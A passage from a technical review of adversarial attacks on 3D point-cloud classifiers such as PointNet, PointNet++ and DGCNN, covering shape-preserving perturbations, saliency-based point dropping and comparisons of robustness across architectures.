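SI-Adv's result differs greatly from Liu and colleagues' 26.0%, although both methods aim to keep points on the surface. SI-Adv moves points along tangent planes, which follow the surface closely only where it is nearly flat. On a sphere of radius 1, a point that moves 0.05 along its tangent plane ends up only about 0.001 above the surface, but at the edge of a tabletop the same movement can take it 0.05 beyond the table. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that points can leave the surface at edges and corners, where the estimated normals are also less accurate. These small extensions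 of the outline probably account for part of SI-Adv's success, because PointNet's critical points tend to trace an object's skeleton and extremities.

An attack may not need to change the coordinate system to be hard to notice. *Eidos* (2024) tested its attack with and without SI-Adv's coordinate transformation, using 100 steps in each case. The transformation made so little difference that the final version left it out.

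### Bending the whole shape

Another approach lets the surface change but makes neighbouring points move together. According to *PWAVEP*, HiT-ADV (2024) chooses regions where the surface is already complex, so changes to the shape stand out less. It then spreads each movement with a Gaussian kernel, which moves points near the centre of the region farther than those around it. In the cage-deformation paper's tests, HiT-ADV succeeded against PointNet on every ModelNet40 cloud.

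CageAttack (2025), the method introduced in that paper, surrounds the object with a cage made of triangles. Each point's position is a weighted average of the cage's corners:

pᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + wᵢₘcₘ

Each point's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, and the attack keeps them fixed while it moves the corners. For example, if a point has a weight of 0.6 for one corner and only that corner moves, by 0.1, the point moves by 0.06 in the same direction. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move by similar amounts and a single point cannot move away from the surface on its own.

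The cage starts as a sphere. The attack adds corners where the object is most curved or has the most points, then spends 2,000 iterations fitting the cage to the object. These two steps make the result smoother. Without them, CageAttack still fooled PointNet 96.6% of the time, but its curvature score was 0.0078 instead of 0.0012. The full version succeeded on 100% of clouds for all six networks tested, including PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, on both CAD models and real scans.

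MAT-Adv (Tang et al., 2025) represents an object as a set of spheres centred on its medial axis, and alters those spheres instead of moving the points directly. Each step leaves out the changes to a random half of the spheres so that the attack doesn't depend on just a few. Clouds rebuilt from unaltered spheres lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the conversion does little harm by itself.

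On ShapeNet Part, another set of CAD models, MAT-Adv fooled PointNet 81.0% of the time with a budget of 0.18 and 99.8% with 0.45. Three attacks that moved points more directly reached 100% at the smaller budget. But after IF-Defense, which rebuilds a clean shape from the points, 42.0% of MAT-Adv's attacks at the larger budget still worked, compared with at most 17.6% for the other attacks in the test.

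| Attack | What it adds to the basic attack | Success on undefended PointNet |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping (Liu and colleagues) | A limit on each point's movement | 77.0% (90.1% without it) |
| Mesh projection (Liu and colleagues) | Points stay on their original triangles | 26.0% (90.1% without it) |
| KNN | A penalty on distance to neighbours | 99.7% |
| GeoA3 (Wen and colleagues) | A penalty on changes in curvature | 100%, targeted |
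| SI-Adv (Huang and colleagues) | Movement within tangent planes | 99.8% |
| HiT-ADV | Smooth changes to selected regions | 100% |
| CageAttack | Points follow the corners of a cage | 100% |
| MAT-Adv (Tang and colleagues) | Points follow the spheres inside the object | 81.0% or 99.8%, depending on budget |

The rows come from different tests, and MAT-Adv's figures are for a different dataset. Even so, most of the methods that keep the surface smooth barely reduce the attack's success rate against an undefended PointNet. The large drops came with Liu and colleagues' fixed limits, which they applied to an attack with only ten steps.

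### Does a small distance make an attack invisible?

People can notice a change even when the Chamfer distance is small. The one-point attack has a two-sided Chamfer distance of only 0.00086, although its point floats far from the object. Moving all 1,024 points by 0.0005 each would give a slightly larger distance of 0.001, but nobody would see the movement because it is less than a hundredth of the typical gap between points.

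Measures of smoothness also rank attacks differently. In the CageAttack tests on PointNet, HiT-ADV changed the curvature less than SI-Adv, KNN or GeoA3. But it had the highest Laplacian loss of the four, which measures how far each point lies from the average of its neighbours. Its loss was 3.6 times GeoA3's. A paper's choice of measure can therefore make its attack look more or less natural.

Asking people is a more direct test. The cage-deformation paper showed ten participants the results of five attacks on 100 clouds and asked them to choose the most plausible version of each cloud. The table compares their choices with the curvature scores for attacks on PointNet.

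| Attack | Share of choices | Curvature score |
|---|---|---|
| CageAttack | 64.0% | 0.0012 |
| HiT-ADV | 20.7% | 0.0013 |
| Mani-ADV, which stretches a flat sheet mapped onto the surface | 9.3% | 0.0183 |
| ε-ISO, which alters a mesh and penalises changes in curvature | 4.5% | 0.0048 |
| Iterative gradient | 1.5% | 0.0072 |

The scores predict people's choices poorly. CageAttack and HiT-ADV had almost the same curvature score, but people chose CageAttack three times as often. They also chose Mani-ADV twice as often as ε-ISO, although Mani-ADV's curvature score was nearly four times as high. Laplacian loss would not have predicted the choices either, because ε-ISO scored almost as well as CageAttack on that measure.

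Participants had to choose one of the five altered clouds even if all of them looked wrong, so the study does not show that CageAttack is invisible. Random guessing would give each attack 20% of the choices, about what HiT-ADV received. The study also left out GeoA3 and SI-Adv. Wen and colleagues had reported that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers preferred GeoA3 to earlier attacks.

A change that people miss may still be easy for software to find. *PWAVEP* connects neighbouring points into a graph and separates their movements into low frequencies, where whole regions move together, and high frequencies, where neighbouring points move in different directions. The paper argues that for the same total squared movement, high-frequency changes can have a smaller earth mover's distance, which measures how much movement is needed to turn one cloud into the other. Attackers who minimise this distance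 would therefore tend to produce fine jitter, which a filter can remove.

The mathematical argument compares upper bounds, so it shows that jitter can keep the distance small but not that every attack will use it. The paper also reports this pattern in real attacks. CageAttack and MAT-Adv avoid some of the jitter by moving whole regions, but this changes the object's actual shape.

### Printed and rescanned objects

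Attacks are harder to carry out on a real object, because a scanner samples its own set of points and won't reproduce the exact positions in the attacker's file. Sliding a point along the surface therefore doesn't affect the scan, and a 3D printer can't make a point that floats in mid-air.

Wen and colleagues designed a second version of GeoA3 to change the surface itself. After each step, it keeps only the part of a point's movement that is parallel to the surface normal, the direction SI-Adv rules out. A further penalty keeps the points evenly spread, so the attack cannot succeed just by crowding them into one area. To make a physical object, the researchers reconstructed a mesh from the altered points, 3D-printed it and scanned the print.

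The cage-deformation paper followed the same steps with CageAttack, and some of the rescanned objects still fooled PointNet. The paper gives no success rate for them, so the test shows that an attack can survive printing and scanning but not how often it does.

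## How does point dropping work, and how much accuracy does it cost?

A dropping attack deletes points and leaves the rest where they are. It creates no outliers or bumps, so the attacker needs no penalty to keep the surface smooth. The attacker only chooses which points to delete. PointNet loses little accuracy when points disappear at random, so the attack's success depends on how well it ranks the points.

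Zheng and colleagues ranked points by their contribution, which is the rise in the classifier's loss L when a point is missing from the cloud X:

contribution of xᵢ = L(X without xᵢ) − L(X)

A point's contribution is positive if the point helps the classifier reach the right answer, and negative if the classifier does better without it.

An attacker can measure the contribution of each point with only 1,024 extra runs of the network. However, the effect of deleting several points is not the sum of their separate effects. In the toy network, deleting D alone changes nothing, but deleting it after C lowers the margin by a further 0.5, because D has become the highest point. To find the most damaging set of 200 points, an attacker would have to test whole sets, and there are about 10²¹⁸ ways to choose 200 points out of 1,024.

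Attacks that shift points can follow the gradient instead of doing this kind of search, but deletion has no gradient because a point is either in the cloud or not.

### Replacing deletion with movement

Zheng and colleagues moved points towards the middle of the cloud instead of deleting them, because a movement can be as small as necessary and so has a gradient, which deletion lacks. An object's surface rarely passes through its middle, and centring the clouds puts the middle in the same place for all of them, so a point there should give the classifier almost no information about the object. Moving a point to the middle should therefore have about the same effect as deleting it.

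The score follows in four steps:

1. **Find the centre.** The centre c is the median of the points' x, y and z coordinates, taken separately. A few outliers can pull an average a long way but barely affect a median.
2. **Change coordinates.** Describe each point by its distance r from the centre and two angles. Moving the point inwards changes only r.
3. **Find the slope.** The loss changes with distance at the rate ∂L/∂rᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − c) / rᵢ, where gᵢ is the ordinary gradient at the point. This is the part of the gradient that points directly away from the centre. Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ raises the loss by −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · δ.
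4. **Rescale the distances.** Replace r with ρ = r^(−α), where α is a positive number. The slope with respect to ρ is −(1/α) · (∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α). The factor 1/α is the same for every point and does not affect the ranking, so Zheng and colleagues left it out.

The result is the saliency score:

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

The slope measures the effect of only a tiny first step inwards, but a point on a wingtip has much farther to move than one on the fuselage. Multiplying the slope by r, the point's distance from the centre, estimates the effect of moving it all the way there, assuming that the slope stays constant. The remaining factor, r^α, gives extra weight to distant points. Zheng and colleagues set α to 1, so if two points have the same slope and one is twice as far from the centre, the farther one scores four times as high. Raising α made the attack slightly weaker.

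### Does moving a point have the same effect as deleting it?

Zheng and colleagues tested moving points to the centre as a substitute for deleting them, using thousands of pairs of clouds. They deleted 100 of the 1,024 points from one cloud in each pair and moved the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same label, right or wrong, in more than 95% of pairs.

Agreement exceeded 95% whether the 100 points were chosen at random, by farthest-point selection or by saliency score, but the first two results are weak evidence. PointNet's prediction usually stays the same when it loses 100 random or evenly spread points, so the two labels would probably match even if the substitution were poor. The saliency result is more informative because losing those points often changes the prediction.

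The check compares labels rather than losses, and it covers only PointNet. In PointNet++ and DGCNN, points that collect at the centre can become each other's neighbours, so the substitution may be less accurate for those models.

### Saliency scores on the toy network

For the toy cloud, the median of each coordinate is 0.25, so the centre is (0.25, 0.25). The example below uses the negative margin as the loss and sets α to 1.

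| Point | Distance from centre, r | −∂L/∂r | Saliency score | Margin after removal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (0, 3) | 2.76 | 0.996 | 7.59 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| A (2, 0) | 1.77 | 0.990 | 3.09 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B (−1, 0) | 1.27 | 0.981 | 1.59 | 0 | 1 |
| D (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores rank the points correctly. The slopes of A, B and C are almost equal, so the ranking comes almost entirely from their distances.

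Each score is an estimate of the point's contribution multiplied by an extra factor of r. Without that factor, the estimates for C, A and B would be 2.75, 1.75 and 1.25, each exactly 0.25 too high. They are too high because they assume that the slope stays constant all the way to the centre. For example, when C moves down, it stops affecting the loss at a height of 0.5, where D becomes the highest point, but the estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising until C reaches 0.25.

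### Deleting a few points at a time

A single set of scores soon becomes out of date because each deletion changes which points matter. Zheng and colleagues therefore deleted the points in small groups:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every remaining point.
2. Recompute the median centre.
3. Score the remaining points.
4. Delete the five with the highest scores.
5. Repeat until the chosen number of points has gone.

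Deleting 200 points takes 40 gradient computations, one per round, while the Carlini-Wagner attack can take thousands.

On the toy network, the first round deletes one point, C. The centre then moves to (0.5, 0), and A and B both score 2.25. D's score rises from 0 to 0.25 because D now supplies the third maximum. The new ranking is also correct, since deleting A or B would lower the margin by 1.5, while deleting D would lower it by 0.5.

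The pseudocode contains a mistake that matters to anyone reimplementing the attack. Throughout the text, Zheng and colleagues describe their attack, "high-drop", as deleting the highest-scoring points, but their pseudocode for it deletes the lowest-scoring ones. For the opposite procedure, "low-drop", the pseudocode deletes the highest-scoring points. The version published at the ICCV conference in 2019 has the same mistake.

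The text is right, because a high score means the loss rises as the point moves inwards. On the toy network, the pseudocode would delete D first and leave the margin at 1. Jung and colleagues' 2026 version of the attack also deletes the five highest-scoring points per round.

### Ranking points by their features

PointNet's max pooling offers other ways to rank points. The simplest is to count how many features each point supplies and delete the points with the highest counts. Zheng and colleagues tried several strategies based on critical points, and this one worked best when they repeated the count after each group of deletions.

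Counting the features a point supplies doesn't measure how much each feature matters to the true class or how far the maximum would fall without the point. In the toy network, A, B and C each supply one feature, so the count ranks them equally.

Zhang and colleagues used both missing pieces of information. When a critical point disappears, the second-largest value of each feature it supplied becomes the new maximum. Their score multiplies the size of that fall by its effect on the true class:

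importance of xᵢ = sum over features j supplied by xᵢ of (change in true-class probability per unit of maximum j) × (largest value of feature j − second-largest value)

The attack deletes the most important point, recalculates the scores and continues one point at a time.

If we use the margin instead of the probability, the toy scores are 2.5 for C, 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for D. These scores equal the contributions exactly because the toy network's last step only adds up the maxima. PointNet's final classifier is more complicated, so its scores are approximations.

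Scores that are accurate for single points can still be a poor guide to deleting 200 of them. Suppose the toy cloud contains two copies each of A, B and C. No single deletion changes any maximum, so every contribution is zero. Zhang and colleagues' scores are therefore all zero too, and their attack cannot rank the points. The saliency scores are 9 for C, 4 for A and 1 for B, in each case for the copy that receives the gradient. Zheng and colleagues' attack would delete one copy of C and then the other, which takes the margin to −1.5.

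Real clouds have a milder version of this problem because they are dense. Most critical points have a close neighbour that can replace them, so the gap between the largest and second-largest values is small even where the whole region is important. Saliency scores don't account for the neighbour and can stay high until the region is gone. This fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that the points their attack deletes always form clusters, such as the base of a lamp.

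### Iterative occlusion

Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, looked for the smallest set of points whose removal changes the answer. Their method, iterative salience occlusion, checks the network's output as it goes:

1. Find the critical points of the current cloud and put them in some order.
2. Go through them in that order, deleting a point only if this does not raise the network's confidence in the true class.
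3. If the answer is still correct, find the new critical points and continue.
4. Once the answer is wrong, try putting each deleted point back, and keep it if the answer stays wrong.
5. If time remains, start again with a different order and look for a smaller set.

Step 4 restores points that the attack didn't need to delete. Suppose the attack on the toy network deletes B first, which brings the margin to zero, and then C, which brings it to −3. Putting B back leaves the margin still negative, at −1.5, so the attack restores B and needs only one deletion.

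Wicker and Kwiatkowska proved that the method finds the smallest possible set if it tries every order. But they found that a ModelNet cloud of 2,048 points typically has 450 to 500 critical points for PointNet, which is far too many to try in every order. In their experiments, they stopped the search after two seconds per object on ModelNet10, a ten-class subset of ModelNet, and after five seconds on ModelNet40.

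They also proved that an attacker can find PointNet's critical points without seeing inside the network, by deleting each point in turn and checking whether the output changes. Deleting a non-critical point never changes the output, but deleting a critical point changes the pooled features. By their theorem, the output then changes too, provided that no weight in the final classifier is zero.

A point can meet that condition and still have no effect on the output when deleted alone. PointNet's classifier contains units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a small change in the pooled features may leave all the affected units at zero. An attacker loses little by overlooking such a point. The attacker needs to see the classifier's scores, however, because deleting one point out of 2,048 almost never changes the label.

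The black-box version queries the classifier once per point each time it recalculates the critical set. On real scans from KITTI, a self-driving dataset, it lowered accuracy by exactly as much as the version with access to PointNet's internals, but took an average of 24.3 seconds per object instead of 5.1.

### Ranking points without a gradient

In a PointNet without alignment networks, non-critical points have no gradient, so their saliency scores are zero even if they would become important after a few deletions. Recalculating the scores after deletions solves this problem but requires more computation.

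Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, proposed a score that needs no recalculation. They add up the absolute values of a point's features just before max pooling. A point with large features scores highly even if another point's features are all slightly larger.

Setting negative features to zero leaves the toy maxima unchanged and gives C a score of 3, A a score of 2, and B and D a score of 1 each. D's score is now positive, which reflects its role as a reserve, but it is the same as B's, even though B matters more at the start.

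Levi and Gilboa deleted between 10% and 90% of each ModelNet40 cloud, starting with the highest-ranked points, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means the ranking was better at identifying important points.

| Ranking used on PointNet | Area under the accuracy curve |
|---|---|
| Random | 68.7 |
| Critical points | 64.1 |
| Ordinary gradient | 62.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.5 |
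| LIME, which fits a simple model to samples of the network's behaviour | 50.7 |
| Sum of feature sizes (Levi and Gilboa) | 39.2 |

Deleting points based on critical points or ordinary gradients worked only slightly better than deleting them at random. Levi and Gilboa attribute this to the zero gradients, because both methods delete the remaining points in an arbitrary order once the critical points are gone.

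The test shows that an attacker can do much better than chance without a gradient or the object's true label. Calculating the feature sizes took 0.003 milliseconds, compared with 6 milliseconds for the gradient. The test did not include Zheng and colleagues' iterative attack, so it does not show that feature sizes would beat recalculated saliency scores.

In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) predicted which points to drop without using the victim model. They calculated 14 properties of each point from the cloud's geometry, including the point's distance from the centroid, the number of points within 0.1 of it, and its distance from the weighted average of its neighbours, which tends to be large at edges and corners. They then used linear regression to learn which properties predict the points that conventional attacks select. The resulting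 attack did significantly better than random deletion on PointNet and three other networks.

### How much accuracy PointNet loses

Zheng and colleagues tested PointNet on ModelNet40 and on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to point clouds. They deleted 200 of the 1,024 points in each cloud.

| How they chose the 200 points | Accuracy on ModelNet40 | Accuracy on 3D-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
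| At random | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| Number of features supplied | 58.1% | 80.0% |
| Saliency score | 44.3% | 49.2% |

The saliency attack cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 by about half, while random deletion had almost no effect. With 600 points removed, accuracy fell to nearly zero under the attack but stayed above 80% under random deletion.

All three rows come from the same network, so they give the cleanest comparison between ranking methods. An attack that targets critical points by count lowers accuracy considerably, but using the gradient to account for the true class lowers it further, so critical points are only part of the explanation.

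Zhang and colleagues' more elaborate score did less damage than the simple count. Their PointNet began with an accuracy of 89.2%.

| Points deleted, out of 1,024 | Accuracy (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 87.5% |
| 12 | 86.5% |
| 20 | 83.9% |
| 40 | 78.9% |
| 100 | 69.3% |
| 200 | 67.6% |

The first 100 deletions lower accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the next 100 lower it by less than two. Much of this difference probably arises because the score does not account for near-duplicates. The attack starts with isolated points that have no good replacement. When those run out, the gaps are small everywhere and the scores are of little use for choosing which points to drop.

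The alignment networks may also matter, because deleting a point can change the matrices they produce. Zhang and colleagues' score is based only on the final pooling layer, so it leaves out this effect. The saliency score includes it because it uses the gradient through the whole network.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's results look much worse for PointNet. Removing 25% of the points left it with 17.9% accuracy on ModelNet40, compared with 79.4% after random removal. Their set-up differed in several ways, so this figure is hard to compare with the others.

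| | Zheng and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wicker and Kwiatkowska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in each cloud | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Points removed | 200 (19.5%) | 200 (19.5%) | Up to 512 (25%) |
| Accuracy before the attack | About 89% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 44.3% | 67.6% | 17.9% |
| Objects tested | 2,468 | 2,468 | 200 |
| Deletions between updates | 5 | 1 | Checks the output at each deletion |
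| Can restore points | No | No | Yes |

Wicker and Kwiatkowska removed a larger share of each cloud than Zheng and colleagues did, and their network was less accurate to begin with. Their 17.9% figure comes from only 200 test objects, so it has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. Their attack also has a real advantage because it tests every deletion on the network and can try several orders, whereas Zheng and colleagues' attack never checks whether a deletion helped.

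An attack that drops 512 points can delete all of the original 450 to 500 critical points. Some clouds are still classified correctly because other points become critical as the first ones are removed.

The best-known figure from Wicker and Kwiatkowska's paper, reported in its abstract, is 0% accuracy after the removal of at most 6.5% of the input. That result is for VoxNet, which works on voxels, not for PointNet. PointNet still classified 4.1% of ModelNet40 objects correctly when the attacker could remove half the points.

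### Weaker effects on real scans

Wicker and Kwiatkowska also cut 5,000 objects out of KITTI's laser scans, using hand-drawn bounding boxes. They kept only objects with enough points to be easily recognisable, and trained PointNet to classify each one as a car, a truck or something else.

| Share of points removed | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | KITTI | KITTI, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
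| 25% | 27% | 17.9% | 49.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.1% | 37.5% | 72.0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.5% |

After losing a quarter of the points, PointNet kept about two-thirds of its accuracy on KITTI but less than a quarter of it on ModelNet40. This is probably partly because KITTI has only three classes, so there are fewer similar objects to confuse. PointNet also did better on ModelNet10, which has fewer classes than ModelNet40.

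Training may also matter. A laser scanner records an object from one side, so most KITTI objects already lack large parts of their surface. A network trained on such scans can't rely on every part being present. The experiments don't separate these two explanations, because the datasets differ in both respects.

### The gain from dropping low-scoring points

Deleting points with negative scores should lower the loss, and Zheng and colleagues found that it did. Low-drop raised PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 91.4%, which corrected about a fifth of its errors. Accuracy on 3D-MNIST rose by nearly one percentage point. Using more than one round of scoring helped only slightly.

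The deleted points were scattered across the object rather than clustered, and Zheng and colleagues compared deleting them to removing noise. In PointNet, such points can supply features that act as evidence for a wrong class. The toy network has no such points because increasing any maximum increases its margin.

Low-drop needs the true label to choose which points to remove, because the saliency score uses the loss for the true class. Its accuracy gain is therefore not available when classifying objects whose labels are unknown. Using the network's own prediction instead would remove the points that count against that prediction, even when it is wrong. Low-drop is useful as a check on the saliency scores, since it shows that their sign is informative as well as their size.

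### Dropping 200 points in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 attack, usually called "Drop" or "Drop-200", is still the standard dropping test. In 2026, Jung and colleagues ran it on an undefended PointNet with the original settings, dropping 200 points, five per round. Accuracy on ModelNet40 fell from 87.6% to 36.1%, lower than the 44.3% in the original paper. The difference probably comes from how the two networks were trained.

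On ScanObjectNN's real scans, PointNet's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 45.9%. It lost a smaller share of its accuracy on scans (43%) than on CAD models (59%), as in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's KITTI test. ScanObjectNN also has only 15 classes, compared with ModelNet40's 40, and many of its objects have missing parts.

In November 2025, Gu and colleagues tested Drop-200 on a point-cloud model that learns from paired images and text. Its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 53.0% on ModelNet40 and from 52.7% to 49.0% on ScanObjectNN. The model was much less accurate than PointNet before the attack, so its smaller declines in accuracy do not show that it handles missing points better.

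| Victim, undefended | Dataset | Before | After dropping 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet (Zheng and colleagues, 2018) | ModelNet40 | About 89% | 44.3% |
| PointNet (Jung and colleagues, 2026) | ModelNet40 | 87.6% | 36.1% |
| PointNet (Jung and colleagues, 2026) | ScanObjectNN | 80.4% | 45.9% |
| Model trained with images and text (Gu and colleagues, 2025) | ModelNet40 | 71.0% | 53.0% |
| Model trained with images and text (Gu and colleagues, 2025) | ScanObjectNN | 52.7% | 49.0% |

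In Jung and colleagues' ModelNet40 test, dropping points did less damage to PointNet than any of the other ten attacks, each of which left it with at most 12.5% accuracy. This may be because PointNet uses max pooling. In a version without alignment networks, deleting points can lower the maxima but not raise them. Deletion can therefore remove signs of the true class but not add signs of another, whereas moving a point can do both.

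PointNet++ and DGCNN kept more of their accuracy than PointNet under the same dropping attack, in both 2018 and 2026.

### Is dropping a fair attack?

An adversarial example is supposed to look like the original object to a person. Dropping points can break that condition by removing the part that makes the object recognisable. If a lamp loses its base and the classifier labels it as something else, the new label may be a reasonable description of what is left. Xiang and colleagues avoid this problem by not allowing points to be deleted.

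Zheng and colleagues report evidence for this objection, since people also mistook several of their attacked clouds for other objects. In one example, deleting 5% of a bench's points changed the network's answer and, according to the paper, could mislead people too.

They presented this as a strength because they mainly wanted to explain what the network relies on. If the network and a person both need the base to recognise a lamp, the saliency map has marked a meaningful part. The same agreement weakens the method as an attack, because a mistake that people also make is not specific to the network. Later benchmarks adopted the method as an attack, but their accuracy figures don't separate mistakes that only the network makes from those that people make too.

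Naderi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. If geometry alone can predict which points to drop, those points matter partly because of the object's shape, not only because of a flaw in one network. Naderi and colleagues describe them as part of what makes an airplane an airplane.

One reason to study point dropping is that real scanners also lose points. Zhang and colleagues argue that critical points are especially likely to go missing because they tend to lie on edges and corners. Wicker and Kwiatkowska cite self-driving cars, whose sensors usually capture an object from one angle and often only in part. In their opening example, PointNet classifies a man in a winter coat as a plant after the point cloud loses 32 of its 2,048 points.

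In this view, the right answer depends on the object, not on the points that remain. A classifier that labels a pedestrian behind a parked car as a plant has made a dangerous mistake, even if a person looking at the same points would also be unsure. But if the remaining points could belong to either object, no classifier could reliably give the right answer, and the test measures how much information the attacker removed rather than how well the network used what was left.

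The deletions in these experiments also differ from real occlusion. A parked car hides one connected region, whose location depends on where the sensor is. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack can remove single points from anywhere on the object and leave their neighbours in place. Zheng and colleagues' clusters look more like real occlusion, but the method doesn't require that an obstacle could hide them all from one viewpoint. The attacks therefore show how harmful losing a given number of points can be, but they don't show how often a real scene would cause that loss.

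The objection is weaker when the attack removes only a few scattered points. Zhang and colleagues' attack lowered PointNet's accuracy by about ten percentage points by deleting 40 points, or 4% of the cloud, and they describe the resulting clouds as hard to tell from the originals. The bench lost a similar share of its points, so whether an object remains recognisable also depends on where the points are removed. Deleting 40 points spread along the edges leaves most of the shape visible, whereas deleting 50 from one place can remove a whole part.

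Asking people to label the attacked clouds would show how many of the network's mistakes people also make. Zheng et al. and Zhang et al. give examples but no counts. Without such a study, PointNet's 36% to 44% accuracy after losing 200 points is better evidence that it depends on particular parts of an object than that it makes errors no person would make.

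## Do the three architectures fail differently, and why?

PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN fail differently, but no ranking of the three holds for every attack. Each is the hardest to fool in at least one test, even though DGCNN is the most accurate on clean ModelNet40 clouds and PointNet the least.

The table lists attacks on ModelNet40 against undefended networks whose weights the attacker knows. Each row is one test by one research group. The figures can be compared across a row but not down a column, because the attack budgets, number of points and training differ between rows.

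| Attack | Figure shown | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 200 of 1,024 points (Zheng and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 44.3% | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Drop 200 of 1,024 points (Jung and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 36.1% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Ten gradient steps, whole cloud (Liu and colleagues) | Attack success | 90.1% | 96.4% | – |
| JSMA, at most ten points (Liu and colleagues) | Attack success | 56.4% | 9.8% | – |
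| One point, any distance (Tan and Kotthaus) | Attack success | 98.7% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| FGSM, one step (Alonso and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 62.8% | 73.5% | 80.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps, L∞ (Alonso and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 11.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps, L2 (Alonso and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 80.0% | 84.4% | 55.3% |
| Iterative gradient, 100 steps (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 1.6% | – | 0.0% |
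| PGD (Jung and colleagues) | Accuracy left | 11.7% | 48.2% | 30.6% |

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues plotted the three networks' accuracy against the Chamfer budget of their pointwise gradient attack. DGCNN kept the most accuracy. PointNet++ did worse than PointNet under attack, although it is more accurate on clean clouds, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that high accuracy does not bring high robustness.

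Later results support that conclusion. Alonso and colleagues also tested CurveNet, a newer network that gathers features along curves through the cloud. Its clean accuracy was 90.3%, slightly below DGCNN's 91.4%. Under the L∞ attack, CurveNet's accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 7.5% for DGCNN. When the attacker could add 100 points instead, CurveNet's accuracy fell to 0.4% and DGCNN's to 25.7%.

Averaging over many attacks does not produce a stable order either.

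| Test on ModelNet40 | Attacks | Figure shown | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alonso and colleagues | 7 | Average accuracy | 43.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| | | Lowest accuracy | 11.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 9 | Average accuracy | 32.9% | – | 25.1% |
| | | Lowest accuracy | 1.6% | – | 0.0% |
| Jung and colleagues | 11 | Average accuracy | 6.0% | 41.4% | 14.6% |
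| | | Lowest accuracy | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

The first average leaves out an eighth attack, which combines the gradients of several networks. DGCNN beats PointNet in two of the tests and loses in the other. An average also depends on which attacks the researchers include, and a real attacker would use the one that works best. Under the most effective attacks, all three networks are weak, with accuracies between 0% and 12% and only small gaps between them.

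### Dropping points: PointNet is the weakest

The results for dropping points are the most consistent. PointNet lost more accuracy than the other two networks in both tests that removed 200 of 1,024 points. It also lost the most on Zheng and colleagues' set of 3D digits, where accuracy fell to 49.2% for PointNet, 59.5% for PointNet++ and 76.4% for DGCNN. On ScanObjectNN's real scans, Jung and colleagues measured accuracies of 45.9% for PointNet, 63.0% for PointNet++ and 62.8% for DGCNN.

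DGCNN's lead over PointNet++ is less certain. DGCNN was ahead by almost six percentage points on ModelNet40 in 2018, but in 2026 PointNet++ was ahead by 0.7 points, a difference within the sampling error for 2,468 test objects.

The gap between networks also depends on how many points the attack removes. Alonso and colleagues removed 100 of 2,048 points, about 5%, and each network lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Huang and colleagues removed 200 of 2,048, about 10%, and accuracy fell by 21 percentage points for PointNet and 19 for DGCNN.

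Zheng and colleagues conjectured that DGCNN is robust because it captures both local and global information, which compensates for missing parts, and that PointNet is the most sensitive because it captures no local structure. They also inferred that DGCNN depends more on the whole cloud than on particular points or parts.

When Jung and colleagues deleted random points from clean clouds as part of a test of defences, DGCNN lost far more accuracy than the other two networks. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.3%, while PointNet's fell from 87.6% to 86.1% and PointNet++'s from 89.1% to 87.4%. DGCNN always uses 20 neighbours, so in a thinner cloud each neighbourhood covers a larger area than it did in training. PointNet++ uses a fixed radius, which keeps the area the same. DGCNN tolerates this general thinning worse than PointNet does, even though it resists the loss of important points better.

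Two other things may exaggerate the advantage of the newer networks. First, the saliency score may rank points less accurately on them, since Zheng and colleagues checked its main assumption only on PointNet. The scores still carry some information there, because deleting the lowest-scoring points raised accuracy to 91.1% on PointNet++ and 91.3% on DGCNN. Second, a PointNet++ trained on randomly thinned clouds has already learned to handle gaps.

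### A few large movements or many small ones

Liu and colleagues ran the same seven attacks on PointNet and PointNet++. The table gives success rates on the full 40 classes and on the 16 distinctive ones.

| Attack | PointNet, 40 | PointNet++, 40 | PointNet, 16 | PointNet++, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, whole cloud | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 36.1% |
| One step, per point | 40.0% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 24.7% |
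| Ten steps, whole cloud | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 92.2% |
| Ten steps, per point | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% | 91.6% |
| Ten steps, each movement limited to the typical gap between points | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 70.6% |
| Ten steps, points kept on the mesh | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| JSMA | 56.4% | 9.8% | 40.9% | 2.5% |

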